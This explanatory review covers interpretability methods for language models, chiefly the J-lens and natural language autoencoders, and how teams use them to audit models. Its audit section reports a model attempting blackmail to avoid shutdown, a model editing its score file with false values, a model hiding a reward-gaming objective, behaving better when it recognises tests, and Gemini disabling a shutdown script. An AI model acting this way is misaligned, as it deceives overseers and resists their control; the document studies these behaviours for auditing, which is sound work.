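The average covers a thousand prompts that resemble training text, and every pair of positions in which t′ is the same as t or comes after it. This gives one matrix for each layer. To read the residual stream at a particular position, the researchers multiply it by the matrix for that layer and treat the result as if it were the model's final vector:

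word scores = unembedding × normalised (J at layer L × residual stream at layer L)

The words with the highest scores are the readout. Each word in the vocabulary also has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. Researchers can use this vector to add the word's concept to the residual stream or remove it.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the concept's role in that prompt. In the question about the end of World War II, 1945 was option B. Suppose that in this prompt the model's "1945" state raises the logit of "B" by 2 and the logit of "1945" by 1, while in three other texts it raises only "1945", again by 1. The averages across all four are 0.5 for "B" and 1 for "1945". Over a thousand prompts, the link to "B" would almost disappear, and the lens would show "1945".

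Golden's matrices reproduced the output for one prompt almost exactly but didn't work for other prompts. The J-lens is less accurate, but it applies the same translation to every text.

An older method, the logit lens, multiplies the intermediate vector directly by the unembedding. This assumes that every layer represents concepts in the same way as the last one, which is reasonable near the end of the model, where it and the newer lens largely agree, but wrong in earlier layers. Another older method, the tuned lens, trains a map at each layer to predict the model's eventual output. On prompts that need an unstated intermediate step, it tends to show the answer instead of that step.

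In one demonstration, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the readout contained "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven" in later ones. In the final layers it switched to the rest of "crookedly", and the calculation never appeared in the output.

The lens can also show a concept that the model has inferred from the user's words. In another prompt, a user mentioned taking Tylenol and added that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the readout contained "safe" when the dose was 1,000 mg, and "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 mg. The readout from the version of the model without assistant training contained only words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

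### Swapping a concept in mid-computation

A word in a readout could be a by-product that nothing else in the model uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout of the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then measured how strongly the residual stream pointed along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left the part of the stream at right angles to both vectors unchanged. The model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

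They repeated the swap on 50 factual questions with one unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer itself, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The two swaps should work at the same depth if the "spider" vector already contained some of "8" and the swap changed the answer without changing any reasoning.

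The lens could also have picked out one of many equally good descriptions of the intermediate concept. The researchers therefore built a second description without the lens. They averaged the model's activity over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into a part made of up to 25 J-lens vectors, which typically accounted for 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping each part on 90 questions gave these results:

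| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| The part made of J-lens vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-lens vectors held at their normal values | 6% |

In the last row, the remainder had some effect on its own, but most of that effect disappeared when the concept couldn't re-enter the small part that the lens reads. The model therefore seems to use the concept through that part, even though most of the activity that represents the concept lies elsewhere.

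In longer calculations, the lens shows intermediate results in order. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21 first, then 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the last layers. Patching experiments showed that the same depths mattered for the result. In a rhyming couplet, replacing the planned word "fight" with "light" also changed the word before it, from "coming" to "morning". This resembles the planning that Lindsey and colleagues found with transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

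A model can use a single concept in many calculations. After the researchers replaced the concept "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in response to three different prompts. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept had been weak in the readout, so the model may represent those concepts in a form that doesn't match the vector for any single word.

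### Switching off the whole set

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that a few J-lens vectors can combine to form. To find out what the model needs it for, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would affect its reasoning and not simply prevent it from producing the answer.

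The model still wrote fluently. Even when the removal covered the widest range of layers, it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell from near perfect to near zero. Its performance at translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

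The model could solve mathematical problems with or without writing out its working, and removing the vectors did much less damage when it wrote out the steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written text then holds the intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

Removing ten vectors at every position is a large intervention, and general disruption could cause some of the harm. The tasks that survived are evidence that it doesn't cause all of it. But those tasks tended to need only a choice or a short extract, while many of the damaged ones needed longer output, where a small error at one step can affect every later step.

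### Which links in a chain the model could voice

In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a time. Together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the residual stream, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. The swaps show that a small share of the activity can determine the answer to a question, so these vectors could still account for more than a tenth of the model's behaviour.

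Most activity therefore does not represent concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features write in directions close to the J-space, and most of the rest handle grammar and other routine processing. A complete chain from an input word to the output would probably contain both kinds of feature.

A concept can also matter for one task and not another. When Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task was. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model named French as the language of the passage and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The continuation must have relied on other information about the language, so finding a relevant word in the readout isn't enough to show that the model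 uses that concept for the task.

In other cases the concept appears in the readout only when the model is asked about it. A model that continues a text with fixed-width lines has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the readout during this task, and swapping the numbers did not change where the lines broke. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65.

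The J-space also relies on particular attention heads to carry concepts from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of middle-layer heads that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and accurately. They then added a concept to the model's activity and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Switching off these heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. In ordinary text, it changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads from the same layers.

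These results have some bearing on semantic leakage. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept sometimes appeared in the readout, though it almost never did without that instruction. Just mentioning a concept could have almost as much effect as telling the model to focus on it. A word like "yellow" could therefore stay active even when there is no reason to use it. But the models copied the sentences exactly, so the experiment doesn't show that such a concept changes unrelated text.

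### Objections to the lens, and an improved version

The lens's most obvious limitation is that it has one vector per token, so it can't show a concept that needs several. A reader has to notice that "prompt" and "injection" belong together, for example, and some abstract concepts may be spread over so many words that nobody would recognise them. Gurnee and colleagues have tried methods for phrases but expect that better ones are possible. A list of words also doesn't show how they are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to three.

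In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The model may not yet have formed any concepts it could put into words, or the averaged matrix may be too crude to find them so far from the output. A test that didn't use the lens gives partial evidence that something changes at this depth. The researchers gave the model a blend of the embeddings for two country names and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activity shifted gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it settled close to the activity for one country or the other.

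They added that analysis during an exchange with outside reviewers. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) discusses the paper's comparison with global workspace theory, which describes conscious access in the brain as the sharing of selected information among many specialised processes. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for evidence that concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-nothing way, and they doubted that 25 active words meant 25 separate thoughts. A further experiment supported that doubt. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the readout at once across all the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer.

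The same collection includes a review by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team. He thinks there is strong evidence that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory that many parts of the model can use. But he considers the J-lens a noisy approximation to that memory, since it misses some concepts and produces false positives, and he sees no reason to think it is the only way to read the memory. He also notes that a lens identifies the variables in a computation but reveals little about how the model calculates them.

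Nanda's team reproduced some of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But on some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, as it would if the two vectors overlapped. Nanda considers the comparison of depths in Claude good evidence that overlap doesn't explain the results in that model. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large production models, and they don't know whether smaller ones have an equally rich J-space, a less reliable one or none at all.

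Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes an improved version, the J++ lens. Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey explain that some positions in the thousand prompts contribute very noisy Jacobians, which distort a simple average. So they sort the activity at each layer into clusters, calculate a Jacobian for each cluster, and combine these using learned weights. In practice the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The new lens also filters out spurious words and changes how the backward pass treats the model's layers. The latter idea comes from another variant, the R-lens.

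The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can directly replace the original. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version. Even with better averaging, it still can't name a concept that has no single-token word.

### Auditing Claude with the lens

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens on Claude models in several tests that gave the models a reason to misbehave. In one, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the readout contained "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional".

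Those last two words suggest that the model recognised the situation as a test. To find out whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for 28 words and word fragments related to tests and fiction, then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 out of 180, or 7%.

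Nanda raises a simpler possibility. Removing the vector for "fake" makes the model less likely to write "fake", and the rest of the text may change if its reasoning doesn't mention a test. The unaltered runs allow a rough check. The model didn't mention a test in about 52 of them, and it didn't attempt blackmail in any of these either. If leaving out the mention were enough to produce a 7% blackmail rate, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs would be only about 2%. This only weakly favours an effect of the unspoken concept, because the runs come from just six prompts and those without a mention may differ in other ways.

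For most prompts, nobody knows what the model was thinking, so a plausible readout is hard to check. Models with a deliberately trained flaw provide a better test. One model had learned to cater to supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this from users. "Reward" or "bias" regularly appeared among the readout's top 25 words just before its responses, even on unrelated questions such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in the readouts of a comparison model without the hidden objective, or when the logit lens was used on the flawed model. An auditor who didn't know about the objective would still have had to notice two ordinary words among many others.

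The researchers also used the lens before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that recorded its score. As it typed the false values, the readout contained "manipulation". The transcript already showed the edit, and the lens added evidence about how the model represented what it was doing.

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the J-space through training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that applied to the situation. They never trained it on the behaviour they wanted. In new tests, the model had to report on its work after a transcript in which it had invented a software bug, and it was not asked to reflect. Its average dishonesty score, where 1 means presenting the bug as real, fell from 0.25 before training to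 0.07 after. Removing the J-lens vectors of 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score. This is unusually direct evidence that unspoken concepts can change what a model writes.

### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words leaves much of the interpretation to the reader. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published two months before the J-lens paper, introduced a method that uses two language models to produce sentences instead. One model turns an internal state into a written description, and the other reconstructs the state from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the state's information.

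According to a summary on the website Noqta, Anthropic used the method in its audit of Opus 4.6. The descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test, without saying so, in about 16% of tasks that involved destructive code and 26% of coding benchmark questions. The figure was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. This difference is some evidence against false alarms, since a method that falsely reported suspicion would probably have done so in ordinary conversations too.

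*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* also tested whether automated auditors could discover why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Auditors with access to the descriptions did better than those without, and some succeeded without seeing the model's training data. Noqta gives their success rate as 12% to 15%, compared with less than 3% for the alternatives, so they still failed most of the time.

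The main weakness is that a fluent description can be false. The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace a given statement to the part of the internal state that produced it, and that the model writing the description may make things up. Rebuilding the state is only a partial safeguard, because a mostly accurate description could pass this check despite a wrong detail that has little effect on the result.

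The J-lens is less expressive, but a fixed calculation produces every word in its readout, and researchers can test a word by removing its vector. They can therefore use the sentence descriptions to suggest what to look for, then swap or remove vectors to test whether it affected the behaviour. Neither method shows every step from the words of the prompt to the output.

### Why two leading teams changed course

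Several of the best-known results about feature chains came from work that aimed to explain a whole model in terms of its parts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped pursuing this goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now chooses problems it considers important for safety, tries the simplest methods first, and measures progress by results on specific tasks.

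One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. During 2024 it judged them largely by how closely they reproduced a model's activity with few active features. In hindsight, Nanda and colleagues don't know what level of error would be good enough, so they couldn't tell how much an improvement mattered. They learned more from practical tasks, though many results were negative. They had predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this mostly proved false. Attempts to use features to make a model forget knowledge also went poorly.

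Nanda and colleagues still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but they recommend collecting suitable examples and using a simpler method when researchers already know what they are looking for.

The main example comes from the audit of Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering direction for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than this simpler kind of steering.

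In another case, the DeepMind team needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3) that the team had long focused on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of detail.

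Part of the reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may be becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and tried to conceal forbidden actions. Someone investigating such an incident often needs to know what the model was considering when it acted, or which part of the context led to its decision. A partial answer within days can be more useful than a complete map of the model years later.

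### The case for continuing with full explanations

Neither change of direction shows that full explanations are impossible. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that the more ambitious approach would work with more time, and they want part of the field to continue with it, though their team disagrees about how large a part. Their argument is about where an additional researcher would be most useful, given that very capable AI may arrive soon.

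In a reply to Nanda and colleagues, one commenter objected that the most important discoveries are almost impossible to justify in advance. The commenter's example was Newton, who couldn't have predicted what mechanics would make possible and might have chosen a smaller problem if he had needed results within ten years. The example is biased, since people remember the open-ended projects that succeeded. Still, dropping any line of research that shows no benefit after a few weeks risks missing important discoveries.

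*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if methods have to beat simple alternatives on a practical task, the ones that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding of the model. In the Gemini case, reading the model's reasoning worked and took less effort, but it gave researchers no practice for a future case in which the written reasoning is missing or misleading.

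Some researchers and companies are still interested in the larger goal. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. Commercial interest could pay for the experiments that would settle how readable neurons are, but it is not evidence that Cammarata is right about this.

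The J-lens gives another reason to keep studying the links between units. It depends on earlier, more theoretical research, including the logit lens and the practice of treating a network as linear around one input. In the blackmail scenario, it showed that "fake" was active but not which words in the emails had activated it, and that gap matters for investigations. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism that brings a concept into the J-space. Finding it would mean tracing the links back to the input.
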